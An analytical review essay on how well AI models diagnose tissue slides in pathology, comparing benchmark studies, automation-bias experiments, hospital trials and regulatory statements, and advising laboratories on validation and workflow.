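Gemini was also more consistent than Claude Haiku. It changed its answer at least once on 2 of the 58 images, while Claude Haiku did so on 50. Stated confidence was little help in spotting errors, since it averaged only 5.6 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

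In another condition, the team replaced the tissue image with a black-and-white map showing the positions of some cell nuclei. Accuracy dropped to 49.6%, but average confidence was 67.6 and was slightly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. A laboratory that sent only the low-confidence answers to a doctor would have missed many errors.

Gemini's perfect score calls for some caution because the model may have been trained on these images, which have been public since 2008 and have the diagnosis in their file names. Güler and colleagues doubt that memory explains the result, because Gemini did no better than chance on the nuclei maps, which carry the same labels. Their argument is reasonable but not decisive, since a model could link a distinctive photograph to its label without doing the same for a sparse map. The set also has only 58 images, so the true error rate could be about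 5% even though Gemini made no errors.

### The same slides, shown differently

Unlike breast images of this kind, whole slides are too large to show a model directly, so researchers cut them up. How they do this can matter more than which model they choose. Weihrauch, Buckley and colleagues (2026) tried 72 ways of showing slides to GPT-5 in *How Seemingly Inconsequential Design Choices Dictate Performance of LLMs in Pathology*.

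In earlier work by Buckley's team, GPT-5 scored 9.2% at identifying the type of cancer from a thumbnail of the slide. It scored 15.1% with the usual majority vote over 30 small patches and 43.9% with the best arrangement. On a second task, naming the organ, the best arrangement raised the score from 38.1% to 71.6%.

Most of the improvement came from putting all the patches into one request, so the model could compare them, and from using larger patches at lower magnification. The researchers' recommended setting uses 20 patches instead of 30, but each patch is four times as wide in pixels and each pixel covers twice the distance. Each patch therefore shows 64 times the area, and the whole set shows about 43 times as much tissue.

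The best arrangement helped GPT-5 less with grading prostate cancer, where its score rose from 21.5% to 31.0%. Grading depends on finer detail, and GPT-5 was poor at it however the researchers presented the slides.

Choosing the best of many settings and reporting its score on the same questions inflates the result, so the team also tested its recommended setting on 185 slides from a different archive. Both models did better with that setting than with small patches sent in a single request, but Gemini 3 Flash improved far more (from 32.5% to 55.9%) than GPT-5 (from 32.7% to 36.5%).

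A capable model can therefore score below 10% on whole slides when it is given thumbnails of them, even if it only has to classify the cancer. The 8% in the Gemotest study is about what one would expect from thumbnails, though this doesn't show that the researchers used them.

### What a model can learn from 2.3 million slides

Vorontsov, Shaikovski and colleagues (2026) describe PRISM2, a pathology model, in *End-to-end multimodal pathology foundation model with clinical dialogue*. They trained it on 2.3 million slides and about 685,000 reports from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, and used a language model to turn the reports into 14 million questions and answers. Many of the team worked at Paige, a company that sells AI tools for pathology.

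PRISM2 first cuts a patient's slides into small tiles, and the foundation model Virchow2 turns each tile into an embedding. Another network condenses these embeddings, often thousands of them, into 256 sets of numbers. A fairly small language model then processes those sets together with a question such as "Is malignant tumor present?"

The team doesn't simply take the more probable answer. It gives each possible answer c a score:

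score(c) = log P(c | question, slides) − log P(c | question)

The second term is the probability of the same answer when the model has the question but no slides. Suppose PRISM2 gives "yes" a probability of 75% without slides and 60% with them. "Yes" is still the more probable answer, but the slides have made it less likely. The score for "yes" is log(0.60/0.75), or −0.22, and the score for "no" is log(0.40/0.25), or 0.47, so the final answer is "no".

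This is a clever defence against the guessing described earlier, because an answer can be selected only if evidence in the slides supports it. But the subtraction also removes any correct information the model has about how common a disease is.

The researchers tested PRISM2 on detecting invasive cancer, using 2,947 prostate samples, 1,691 breast samples and 753 lymph node samples from breast cancer patients. Without further training, it matched Paige's commercial tools for prostate and breast and did better than the company's lymph node tool. All three tools are approved for diagnostic use in Europe, and the US regulator has authorised the prostate tool.

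They also trained a simple classifier on PRISM2's output to detect 16 types of cancer. Given one random specimen with cancer and one without, the classifier would rank the one with cancer higher 96.7% of the time. The figure for the seven rare types was 95.7%, so it performed almost as well on rare cancers when it only had to detect whether cancer was present.

These comparisons were with a company's own products and included no pathologists, so they don't show whether PRISM2 can match a doctor. Memorial Sloan Kettering scanned all the training slides on one manufacturer's machines. It also scanned the slides in the 16-cancer test, about half of which came from other institutions, so the test tells us little about how PRISM2 would perform on slides from another laboratory's scanner.

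PRISM2 was much less reliable when it had to choose among more types of tumour. It had to fill in a standard American report form for breast cancer biopsies, which lists 20 types. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.933 at separating the two main types, ductal and lobular. With the full list, it scored 0.519, averaged over the eight types with enough cases to measure. Adjusting the model's probabilities afterwards could have raised that score to 0.731 at best.

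A pathologist also checked PRISM2's output for 50 specimens. Between 7% and 11% of its answers to specific questions contained errors, depending on the type of question. The error rate was much higher when the model was simply told to write a report.

### When the output is a whole report

Lee, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested report writing on a larger scale in an international competition, described in *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Automated Pathology Diagnosis and Report Generation*. They gave the teams 8,494 training slides from seven organs, with matching reports. The models then had to write reports for up to 2,000 new slides using only the scans, as in Gemotest's image-only mode. Results came from 24 teams.

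The highest score in the second and more important round was 0.85. It is tempting to read this as 85% correct, but the score measures how closely the text resembles the reference report:

S = 0.15 × (ROUGE + BLEU) + 0.4 × KEY + 0.3 × EMB

ROUGE and BLEU measure how much wording two reports share. KEY is the number of medical keywords that appear in both reports, divided by the number that appear in either. EMB is a language model's estimate of how similar the reports are in meaning.

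Models could receive substantial partial credit even when they missed a cancer. In one prostate biopsy, tumour made up 5% of the tissue. Three models gave the right diagnosis and grade but estimated that tumour made up 80%, and each scored about 0.975 out of 1. Four others reported no tumour and still scored 0.39 to 0.41, presumably because they had named the organ and the procedure correctly.

The researchers had removed 15.4% of the collection because the slides had technical faults or their experts found the cases equivocal. Even so, the models handled uncertainty poorly, often giving a more specific diagnosis when the reference report left it open. They also often misdiagnosed atypical ductal hyperplasia, an abnormal but non-cancerous growth in the breast, as an early form of cancer. Most models diagnosed a melanoma in the stomach as "chronic gastritis", a mistake that could delay a patient's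 treatment by months.

Still, the competition is evidence that Gemotest's 8% is not the limit of what a model can do with a scan alone. The best models usually produced a sensible report without being told the organ, and some recognised diseases that had fewer than ten examples in the whole collection. Scores also held up on 500 slides from a German hospital that had supplied no training data. But these models were developed for seven known organs and a fixed report template, while the Gemotest models may have been given anything that came into the laboratory.

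### A specialist model that looks better than it is

*Democratising Pathology Co-Pilots* compares ANTONI-α, a pathology model, with MedGemma, Google's open medical model. The test used 317 slides, mostly of skin, breast or colon, from a public archive called HISTAI. When choosing among three possible diagnoses, the best version of ANTONI-α was right in 68% of cases and the larger version of MedGemma in 45%, compared with 27% for random guessing.

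The comparison favored ANTONI-α, which received features from the full-resolution slide and had trained on thousands of other cases from the same archive. MedGemma received a thumbnail less than 900 pixels across, and its answers repeatedly included statements that the cells couldn't be made out. ANTONI-α's score rose from 53% to 68% when the researchers increased the number of training cases from about 2,000 to 18,000. It is unknown how much of its 23-point lead would remain if MedGemma had received adequate images.

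ANTONI-α's F1 score of 81% for detecting neoplasms (abnormal growths, benign or malignant) is also weaker than it looks. The F1 score reflects both misses and false alarms, but 218 of the 317 slides showed a neoplasm, so a program that always reported one would also have scored about 81%. The published figures imply that ANTONI-α raised a false alarm on 74 of the 99 slides without a neoplasm.

### AI and pathologists on the same cases

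In *DALPHIN*, Lems, Moonemans and colleagues (2026) make the fairest comparison with doctors. They collected 300 cases from six countries, covering 130 diagnoses, and tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and PathChat+, a model built for pathology. Thirty-one pathologists, seven of them still in training, answered the same questions about some of the cases. On 115 cases, the models can be compared with a specialist in the relevant field and three trainees.

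Everyone saw an overview of the slide and close-ups that the contributing pathologist had chosen, and first had to recognise the organ. The specialists scored more than twice as high as GPT-5 and about 20% higher than Gemini. The researchers then revealed the tissue type and asked for the most likely diagnosis, without a list of options or clinical history. This resembles the Gemotest mode in which the organ is named, except that a pathologist had already found the important areas.

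PathChat+ did better than the trainees on the open diagnosis, and its scores didn't differ significantly from the specialists'. Gemini scored below the specialists, and GPT-5 scored below both groups. Specialised training seems to have made a real difference here, but it doesn't give an advantage on every task. In the September matching study by Zhang and colleagues, described earlier, general models handled tissue from different hospitals better than pathology models did.

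GPT-5 and Gemini also made different kinds of mistake. When asked whether a growth was benign or malignant, GPT-5 called 33.5% of the malignant ones benign, compared with 8.9% for Gemini. Gemini made the opposite mistake more often, calling 19.6% of benign growths malignant. A laboratory would need to plan for different errors depending on which model it used.

PathChat+'s result has some weaknesses. Three of its developers co-wrote the study, although the models' answers were scored the same way as all the others. The scoring measured how closely an answer's wording matched the reference diagnosis, so a wrong disease with a similar name can score well. A test on 115 cases can also miss a moderate gap between a model and a specialist. The researchers report that none of the three models reached specialist level on rare cancers.

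### Tools with one job

Paige PanCancer indicates only whether a slide looks suspicious for invasive cancer, and it covers tissue from 16 parts of the body. In *Using artificial intelligence to prioritize pathology samples*, Rienda, Vale and colleagues (2024) tried a test version on 62 cases from a laboratory in Porto. Half were biopsies and half were larger surgical specimens, which Paige hadn't designed the tool to handle.

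The paper reports an overall accuracy of 90.3%, or 56 correct cases, but it lists seven errors, which would leave 55 correct, or 88.7%. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from about 78% to 94%. The tool missed two of the 34 cancers and raised five false alarms, two of them on tissue that the laboratory had not preserved properly.

In one case, a pathologist had found no cancer in a prostate removed after radiotherapy, but the tool flagged the slide, and extra staining revealed a tumour one millimetre across. However, the tool's marker pointed to healthy glands elsewhere on the slide. The tool may have responded to the tumour and misplaced the marker, or it may have been right by luck. The patient benefited from a corrected report, though the finding didn't change the treatment.

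A tool designed to answer one diagnostic question can miss other diseases. Dippel, Prenißl and colleagues (2024), in *AI-based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics*, tried to address this problem in stomach and colon biopsies. According to The Pathologist's *AI Versus GI Disease*, they used 5,423 slides from two German hospitals. The ten most common diagnoses accounted for 90% of cases, and 56 rarer diseases made up the rest.

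No hospital has enough examples of all 56 to train a model on each one. The researchers instead trained theirs to recognize common findings, so that it could flag anything that didn't fit. BIFOLD's *AI in medicine* explains that the model learned to separate patches showing frequent stomach and colon patterns from patches of other tissues, such as small intestine, which stood in for unfamiliar findings. The tool only needs to detect that a slide is unusual and pass it to a doctor, without naming the rare disease.

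Frederick Klauschen, one of the researchers, estimates in LMU's *AI in medicine* that AI could diagnose a quarter to a third of cases automatically, with pathologists still confirming any disease it finds. This is a sensible division of labour. His estimate is far below the 90% of cases that have a common diagnosis, so even people who are enthusiastic about the technology evidently don't think a disease is safe to leave to the software just because it is common.

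### How one test can give 90% and another 8%

The next table compares the tests on the points that most affect their difficulty.

| Test | Answer required | Organs | What the AI received | Cases | Overlap with training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Güler and colleagues | Benign or malignant | Breast | Small images | Common categories | Possible, images public since 2008 |
| Lems and colleagues | Open diagnosis, among other questions | Many | Overviews and chosen close-ups | Common and rare, but typical in appearance | Unlikely, answers kept private |
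| Vorontsov and colleagues | Mostly yes or no | Many | Whole slides | Common and rare cancers | Different patients, same scanning centre |
| Lee and colleagues | Written report | Seven | Whole slides | Mostly common, equivocal cases removed | Different patients, some of the same hospitals |
| *Democratising Pathology Co-Pilots* | One of three diagnoses, among other questions | Mostly three | Whole slides or thumbnails | Mixed | Different cases, same archive |
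| Rienda and colleagues | Suspicious or not | Many | One whole slide per case | Mixed | Unlikely, outside laboratory |
| Dippel and colleagues | Usual or unusual | Stomach and colon | Whole slides | Ten common diagnoses, 56 rare | Rare diseases left out of training on purpose |
| Gemotest | Probably open diagnosis | Not reported | Scans, method not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

The score a model can get by guessing depends on the type of answer required. Random guesses will be right about half the time on yes-or-no questions but almost never on open diagnoses. One rough way to allow for this is to correct the score as kappa does, using the no-skill score in place of the agreement expected by chance. The six models in the breast study averaged 69.4% and the no-skill score was 55.2%, so the corrected score is (69.4 − 55.2) / (100 − 55.2), or about 32%. Their average may therefore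 reflect no more ability than a score of around 30% on a test where guessing rarely works. This makes the high percentages somewhat less impressive, although the correction can't convert a score on one test into a score on another.

Unlike an open question, a list of options also helps the model by showing it which diseases to consider. PRISM2's score fell from 0.933 to 0.519 when the list was longer, even though the scale already corrected for chance. Cheng, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *PathLang*, found something similar with nine models that match images to written diagnoses. Performance varied with the alternative diagnoses listed, and it also changed when the researchers reworded a diagnosis without altering its meaning.

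The mix of diseases can have an even larger effect. A model that always recognised the ten common diagnoses in the German biopsies and never recognised the other 56 would score 90% on the hospitals' ordinary caseload. On a teaching set with one case of each disease, it would get 10 out of 66, or 15%. Both scores would be correct, but readers would need to know how the cases had been chosen to interpret them.

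Accuracy also falls when a model must complete several steps in a row. Suppose, for illustration, that a model recognises the organ in half of all scans, finds the decisive area in half of those, and then names the disease correctly in a third of the remainder. It would be right in about 8% of cases (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.33). If given the organ and a close-up of the right area, and asked only whether the cells were cancerous, the same model might well reach 90%. Most of the high scores above come from tests that removed one or more of these steps.

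Overlap between test cases and training data can raise a model's score without improving its performance on new patients. This problem is the hardest for outsiders to check, because companies rarely publish what data they used to train their general models. The best protection is to keep the test cases and their answers private, as Lems and colleagues did.

### Where Leiman's conclusion is out of date and where it holds

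For some tasks, Leiman's conclusion seems out of date. Regulators have approved tools that look for cancer in prostate biopsies, and PRISM2 matched one of them without being trained specifically for that task. The prostate-grading models tested in Erbil agreed with pathologists about as well as pathologists agreed with each other. PathChat+ outscored trainees at naming diseases from selected images. Anyone who knew only that AI agrees with a pathologist in at most 43% of cases would badly underestimate these systems.

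General models are improving too. The best proprietary model that Zhang and colleagues tested on CaseScope gave the exact diagnosis in 60.6% of teaching cases, higher than Gemotest's 43%, which included partial matches and was obtained with clinical details. The cases were different, so these results don't measure improvement directly, but they suggest that two well-chosen models might have done considerably better in Leiman's test.

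A defender of Leiman could answer that none of this amounts to diagnosis as laboratories practise it. A tissue sample may show cancer, an infection, an inflammatory disease, several conditions at once or nothing wrong, and the pathologist has to work out which. An approved prostate tool does a small part of that work, and its accuracy there does not mean it will detect a disease it was not designed to find.

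AI models perform worst on the tests that come closest to a pathologist's full job. Even the best model in CaseScope missed the exact diagnosis in almost four in ten cases, although experts had already selected the photographs. GPT-5 called a third of malignant growths benign when it was given selected close-ups and the tissue type. PRISM2 made far more errors in free-form reports than in answers to specific questions.

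These tests were also easier than ordinary work. Lems and colleagues accepted only cases with a characteristic appearance that could be diagnosed from routine stains, and Lee and colleagues excluded those their own experts found equivocal. This is reasonable because a test needs answers that people can agree on, but doubtful cases are a large part of why hospitals employ pathologists. Even on the cases that remained, some models overcalled borderline breast growths.

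On balance, Leiman is right about open-ended diagnosis across organs, and the evidence for that is much stronger than the Gemotest figures alone. But the same verdict shouldn't be applied to a tool that looks for one cancer in one organ. Such a tool needs its own test on the laboratory's own slides, because the laboratory can predict almost nothing about the tool's performance from another model's 8% score on a different task.

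## Using AI suggestions while a doctor makes the diagnosis

Leiman proposed that AI could suggest further possibilities for a doctor to check. The Gemotest percentages can't show whether this would help, because they measure only agreement with the pathologist's report. An assistant would score 100% if it always repeated the doctor's diagnosis, but it would never correct a mistake. One that often disagreed could still help if it sometimes named a disease that the doctor had missed and could confirm by looking again.

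*Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, a British study of skin cancer clinics, shows that an AI system can often disagree with the final diagnosis and still be useful. The study followed 1,230 skin lesions that an AI system had assessed before a specialist saw them. The system gave dermatologists the correct final diagnosis in only 28.6% of cases, but it was highly sensitive to cancer. Its designers had set it to be cautious, so it might call a mole a melanoma even if it put the chance of melanoma at 5%. That causes many wrong answers and unnecessary appointments, but few missed cancers. It is unknown whether the Gemotest models' wrong answers also erred on the side of caution.

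### Corrected diagnoses and spoiled ones

To find out whether an AI assistant helps, researchers need the diagnoses a doctor makes before and after seeing the AI's answer, and a reference standard to judge both. They can then count the wrong diagnoses the doctor corrected and the right ones the doctor abandoned. They should also record the time spent and any extra stains or second opinions.

In a hypothetical example, a pathologist working alone diagnoses 900 of 1,000 cases correctly. The AI is right in 60 of the 100 cases the pathologist gets wrong, but wrong in 150 of the 900 the pathologist gets right. The table shows the results as the pathologist defers to the AI more.

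| Right suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions accepted | Diagnoses corrected | Diagnoses spoiled | Correct in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 30 | 15 | 915 |
| 60% | 20% | 36 | 30 | 906 |
| 75% | 40% | 45 | 60 | 885 |
| 100% | 100% | 60 | 150 | 810 |

The AI is equally good in every row. In the third row it does harm, even though the pathologist accepts right suggestions almost twice as often as wrong ones. If a is the share of right suggestions accepted and w the share of wrong ones, the net gain is

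60a − 150w

This is positive only if the pathologist is more than 2.5 times as likely to accept a right suggestion as a wrong one.

The weaker the AI, the better the doctor must be at telling its right suggestions from its wrong ones. In Gemotest's best mode, 57% of answers did not match the report, which would mean 570 disagreements per 1,000 cases. Suppose the AI were right and the doctor wrong in 30 of them. To avoid adding errors overall, the doctor would have to be up to 18 times as likely to accept a right suggestion as a wrong one. Many of the other 540 suggestions would probably be easy to dismiss, but someone would still have to read them.

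Checking also takes time. At ten minutes each, the 210 disagreements in the invented laboratory would take 35 hours to check, and the pathologist in the first row would correct 30 diagnoses in that time. Some errors are also more serious than others. Evans and Snead (2024), in *Understanding the errors made by artificial intelligence algorithms in histopathology*, argue that researchers should judge AI errors by their effect on patients as well as by technical scores. If the 30 corrections were small changes of grade and the 15 spoiled diagnoses were missed cancers, the tool in the first row would be harmful too.

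### Three pathologists and 104 breast biopsies

In *A Comprehensive AI-Based Approach in Classifying Breast Lesions* (2025), Tahir and colleagues studied Ibex, an Israeli company's diagnostic software, using 104 breast cases. These included 24 invasive or microinvasive cancers and 15 cases of ductal carcinoma in situ, in which the cancer cells are confined to the milk ducts. The other 65 were benign or showed lobular neoplasia, an abnormal growth that raises the risk of cancer.

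CAP TODAY (2025), a magazine for American pathologists, relayed the company's account. Three breast pathologists read every case with and without the AI, and their accuracy rose from 97.1% without it to 100% with it. With the AI, they found lobular neoplasia and specks of calcium they had previously missed.

If the 97.1% refers to cases, the pathologists made three errors without the AI and none with it. McNemar's test then gives a statistic of 3 (3² / 3), below the 3.84 needed for significance. Even with no errors in 104 cases, the true error rate with the AI could still be about 2.9%, the rate observed without it. If the 97.1% refers to all 312 readings, the pathologists made nine errors without the AI and none with it. This is stronger evidence, though three readings of the same slide are not independent.

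These doctors were also specialists who were right almost every time, so the AI could improve their accuracy very little. A general pathologist who sees few breast biopsies might gain more. In the company's release on Business Wire, the Ohio State pathologist Zaibo Li said such tools also reduce review times and additional testing. Those benefits could matter more to a specialist centre than three corrected cases.

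### Prostate biopsies in three English hospitals

The Articulate Pro study tested AI on patients' biopsies during routine work at three National Health Service hospitals. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,613 cases. Of these, 1,049 were reported with the help of Paige's prostate tools, which mark suspicious areas and suggest a grade for any cancer.

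At two hospitals, specialists recorded their own diagnosis for 386 cases before opening the AI's results. They then changed 21 reports (5.4%). Nineteen of the changes were to the cancer's grade. The other two replaced a benign diagnosis, one with low-grade cancer and one with a suspicious but inconclusive growth. Panels of pathologists and treating doctors judged that five changes, or 1.3% of cases, could have affected the patient's care (95% interval about 0.6% to 3.0%).

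The study's rules required an extra stain or another pathologist's opinion in 142 cases, nearly seven for each report that changed. The third hospital gave up this part of the study after 11 cases because it took too long.

It is also unclear how many of the 21 changed grades were better than the original ones. No expert panel set a reference diagnosis, and a second pathologist asked to settle a disagreement could see both the first doctor's opinion and the AI's. This design does reflect how hospitals work.

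The low-grade cancer shows why it can be hard to tell whether the AI improved a diagnosis. The pathologist had noticed the tiny spot, thought it was probably benign and was considering an extra stain, but waited, knowing that the AI's opinion would come next. The AI then flagged the spot. Without the AI, the pathologist might have ordered the stain and found the cancer anyway.

In the final phase, pathologists could see the AI's output from the start. At all three hospitals, they ordered extra stains less often than before the AI was introduced, with odds ratios of 0.50, 0.43 and 0.33. If half of all cases had needed extra stains before, these ratios would mean a drop to 33%, 30% and 25%. Only one of the eight pathologists who answered the final survey thought AI might reduce these requests, so a laboratory should count them instead of asking its staff.

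Results came back 30 hours sooner on average at one hospital. Another had a similar drop that was not statistically significant, and there was no improvement at the third. The fastest hospital had fully integrated the AI with its laboratory software. But these are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes at the same time could have contributed, and some of the pathologists at one hospital were different in the two phases.

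The University of Oxford announced the results in *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026). The study supports the title's claim for specialists who check every case, but it did not follow patients for long enough to measure their health outcomes. Paige helped design the study and two Paige employees co-wrote the paper, but the company did not analyse the data.

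### How often doctors follow wrong advice

A doctor's check is a safeguard only if the doctor rejects bad suggestions. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) tested for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny, in 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them qualified pathologists. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this estimate before genetic tests, which can miss a mutation if a sample contains too few tumour cells. At least two weeks later, the participants repeated the task with estimates from a working AI model, which was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

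The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the participant switched to the AI's side of that line. These switches corrected a wrong estimate 29 times and made a correct one wrong 38 times. Yet the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when participants had a ten-second countdown. For a patient whose DNA test depends on the 25% minimum, the switches matter more than the average error.

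Rosbach and colleagues put the rate of automation bias at 7%, or 38 out of 560. That understates how readily people gave in to the AI, because it could lead them away from a correct estimate only when it was wrong. But the AI may not have caused all 38 errors. People sometimes give different answers when they estimate the same image twice, and no group repeated the task without AI. The Pathologist quoted a report that describes the 7% as "real patients receiving wrong answers". That is incorrect, because this was an online experiment and no patient received a result from it.

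The countdown made these errors larger but not more common. Estimates were off by 28 points on average, compared with 19 without it. More experienced participants relied on the AI less. A related analysis, *When two wrongs don't make a right*, found that AI advice that matched a participant's own mistake tended to reinforce it. This is a particular concern when the AI and the doctor have been given the same misleading referral.

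*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025) used a task closer to ordinary diagnosis. Eight French pathologists classified 115 slides of throat biopsies as normal, mildly abnormal, severely abnormal or invasive cancer. Each pathologist read all the slides once with AI and once without, at least two weeks apart and in random order, so practice could not favour either condition.

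The AI helped overall. Together, the eight pathologists missed about 54 of 312 cancer readings without it and 35 with it. The paper used a one-sided test, which can detect only improvement, and the result would fall slightly short of significance on a standard two-sided test. In five readings, however, a pathologist who had found the cancer without the AI missed it after seeing a wrong AI answer.

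The AI had marked all those wrong answers as low-confidence. Less experienced pathologists still followed it and diagnosed normal tissue or a mild abnormality, while specialists who erred chose a severe abnormality, which is a less dangerous mistake. The researchers suggest a pop-up alert for low-confidence answers, since a written guide and a video tutorial had not been enough. An alert could help with this tool, but Güler and colleagues found that general models' stated confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones.

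The pathologists also agreed with each other more when they used the AI. Laboratories should be careful about treating this as an improvement in itself, because eight doctors who follow the same wrong suggestion will also agree with each other.

Over-reliance can be much stronger than in these two studies. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The first ten AI suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' from 82.3% to 45.5%. The AI was simulated and erred more often than a hospital would tolerate. But a good tool also gives many correct answers before a wrong one, so the experiment may reflect how trust builds in practice.

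Other experiments found smaller effects. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, the AI's false alarms cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers considered unremarkable from 63% to 23%, but had no effect on very experienced readers. Each group provided only 30 such readings.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of X-ray reading, is more favourable to AI. Accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. If those effects didn't depend on how often the AI was wrong, it would improve overall accuracy as long as it was right more than 26% of the time. For students, whose accuracy fell by 9.6 points when the AI was wrong, the threshold would be 42%. These thresholds can't be applied to the Gemotest models, since naming a disease is a different task from judging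 an X-ray, but they show that an imperfect assistant can still be useful.

### Who looks first

A laboratory can let the pathologist see the AI's answer from the start, as in the last phase of Articulate Pro. This is the fastest arrangement, because the doctor can go straight to the marked areas and may feel sure enough to skip an extra stain. It also gives the AI the most influence over the diagnosis. The doctor never records an independent opinion, so the laboratory can't count how many diagnoses the AI corrected or made wrong.

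If the doctor reads the scan before opening the AI's answer, the laboratory has a record of the doctor's unaided diagnosis, and the doctor has a considered opinion to defend. This order takes longer, and doctors may read a scan differently the first time if they know they will look again, as happened with the tiny prostate cancer. According to Browning and colleagues, the US regulator approved Paige's detection tool for use in this order, to confirm a diagnosis the pathologist has already made.

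The AI can also work in the background as a second reader and alert the laboratory only when its answer conflicts with the doctor's draft. This avoids interrupting the doctor over every case and reduces the false reassurance doctors get when the AI repeats their mistakes. This approach suits tools with a simple output, such as "suspicious" or "not suspicious". The Gemotest models would trigger alerts on more than half of all cases, and doctors would soon learn to ignore them.

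*Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* mentions another possible role, in which the AI only sorts the queue so that pathologists see suspicious cases sooner. They still read every case, so a sorting mistake delays a patient's diagnosis but does not directly change it.

For the open-ended suggestions Leiman has in mind, it seems best for the pathologist to read the scan before seeing the models' answers. These models are often wrong, so saving time is a weak reason to show their answers first, and a pathologist who has already settled on a diagnosis can treat the suggestions as a list of things to rule out. A laboratory could show AI answers first, which is faster, only for narrow tools that have proved reliable on the laboratory's own cases.

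### What a laboratory should do before using AI

The first step is to run the AI on the laboratory's own cases without showing the doctors its answers. The cases should be consecutive, because a hand-picked set will contain too few of the folded, faint and ambiguous slides that arrive every week. The test should also cover every scanner in use and include the repeated runs described earlier.

The number of cancers in the test matters more than the number of cases. As in the scanner test, ruling out an error rate above 1% takes 300 cases without a mistake, and here all 300 must be cancers. Before Articulate Pro began, 55% to 76% of prostate biopsies at the three hospitals were malignant, so a hospital like these could collect 300 cancers from about 400 to 550 cases. A laboratory where only 5% of samples are cancers would need about 6,000 cases.

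When the AI and the original report disagree, experts should decide which is right without knowing which answer came from the AI. They should also re-read some cases where the two agree, because checking only the disagreements would miss any mistakes that appear in both.

The next step is to test the doctors with the AI. The design Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues used would suit most laboratories. Each doctor reads the same slides twice, once with AI and once without, with a break in between. The slides must include cases that the AI gets wrong, so that the test measures the harm from bad advice as well as the benefit of good advice.

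The laboratory also needs a rule for disagreements between the doctor and the AI before the first patient's case. In Articulate Pro, if the AI's flag would change a benign diagnosis to suspicious or cancerous, the doctor had to order a stain or ask a colleague. A difference between the two highest cancer grades needed no further check because it seldom changes immediate treatment. This is a sensible way to keep checking manageable. A stricter laboratory could hide the doctor's and the AI's opinions from the colleague, but the answer would take longer.

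Once the AI is in use, the laboratory should store the doctor's first diagnosis, the AI's answer and the final report for at least a sample of cases. Regularly counting how often the AI's answer led doctors to correct a wrong diagnosis or change a right one would show whether they were starting to defer too much. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for prostate cancer management* compares such monitoring to the surveillance of new drugs after approval. It also describes a study in which pathologists found some false alarms useful because they drew attention to areas that deserved an extra stain. The laboratory should also decide in advance what error rate would make it switch the AI off.

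### Who signs the diagnosis

Approving an AI tool doesn't make it responsible for the report. US federal laboratory rules require a qualified person, normally a pathologist, to sign tissue reports, and that person must authorise any electronic signature. EU law regulates the software as a medical product, while member states largely decide who may make and sign a diagnosis. So the European approval mark on Paige's prostate tool allows the company to sell it for diagnostic use, but doesn't allow a hospital to do without the pathologist.

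Russia's health minister, Mikhail Murashko, has taken the same position. On 26 November 2026, the state news site Vesti ran a headline attributing to him the view that the final diagnosis stays with the doctor. This is a policy statement, not a law, so a Russian laboratory would still need to check the rules on pathology reports.

### The minister's 20%

Murashko is much more confident about AI than Leiman. On 4 December, RIA Novosti published *Мурашко заявил о повышении качества медицинской диагностики благодаря ИИ* (2026) ("Murashko reports that AI has improved medical diagnosis"), with a headline saying that AI had raised the quality of diagnosis by more than 20%. He was quoted as saying that Russia had introduced programs that analyse images, and that some publications found a 20% improvement and others a larger one. He did not name the publications or say what they meant by quality.

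The figure could mean very different things without a definition. In the French throat study, AI cut missed cancers by about 35%, but the same result is also a 7% increase in cancers found. Neither number reflects false alarms. Murashko's separate statement that AI nearly doubles breast disease detection has the same problem, because a program can find more disease while also flagging more healthy people.

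The programs also seem to be mainly for radiology. In September, RIA Novosti reported that Murashko said AI assesses CT scans, X-rays and mammograms. AI could improve results there and still do poorly on tissue slides, so the minister's claim does not contradict Leiman's experiment.

The minister still has good reason to be optimistic. Russia carries out more than two million diagnostic examinations a month with AI, according to another RIA Novosti report, and a program can apply the same standard in a remote town as in Moscow. A 20% improvement on a narrow task is plausible, given what assisted pathologists achieved in France. Murashko also told Vesti that doctors systematically recheck the AI and that Roszdravnadzor, the Russian healthcare regulator, blocks tools whose reliability slips and has already done so. If this monitoring works as described, it is the kind a laboratory using AI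 on tissue would need. Publishing the error rates and the reasons for each block would let others judge how well it works.

### Releasing results without a doctor

Biopsies that a specialised tool classifies as benign are the most obvious candidates for release without a doctor's review. They take up a lot of pathologists' time, and the pathologists in Articulate Pro ranked the AI's support for a benign diagnosis as its most useful function.

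The same study shows why this would be premature. In the phase where doctors read first, the published rates imply that the tool found nothing suspicious in about 54 cases. Eleven of those cases had a final diagnosis of cancer or a suspicious growth, and two of the eleven were definite cancers. In the final phase, the tool missed six more cases, all suspicious growths. Paige had not trained the tool to recognise these growths as a separate category, and pathologists often disagree about them, but a patient with one still needs follow-up.

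A convincing test would let the AI mark benign cases for release while pathologists still read every case. If experts then found no cancer in 3,000 marked cases, the laboratory could be 95% confident that the rate of missed cancer was below about one in 1,000. The experts would also have to look for infections, inflammation and other diseases the tool wasn't trained to detect. The cases should come from several laboratories and scanners. Because pathologists also miss disease, the same experts should check ordinary doctors' reports to measure their actual error rate, which is a fair standard for the AI.

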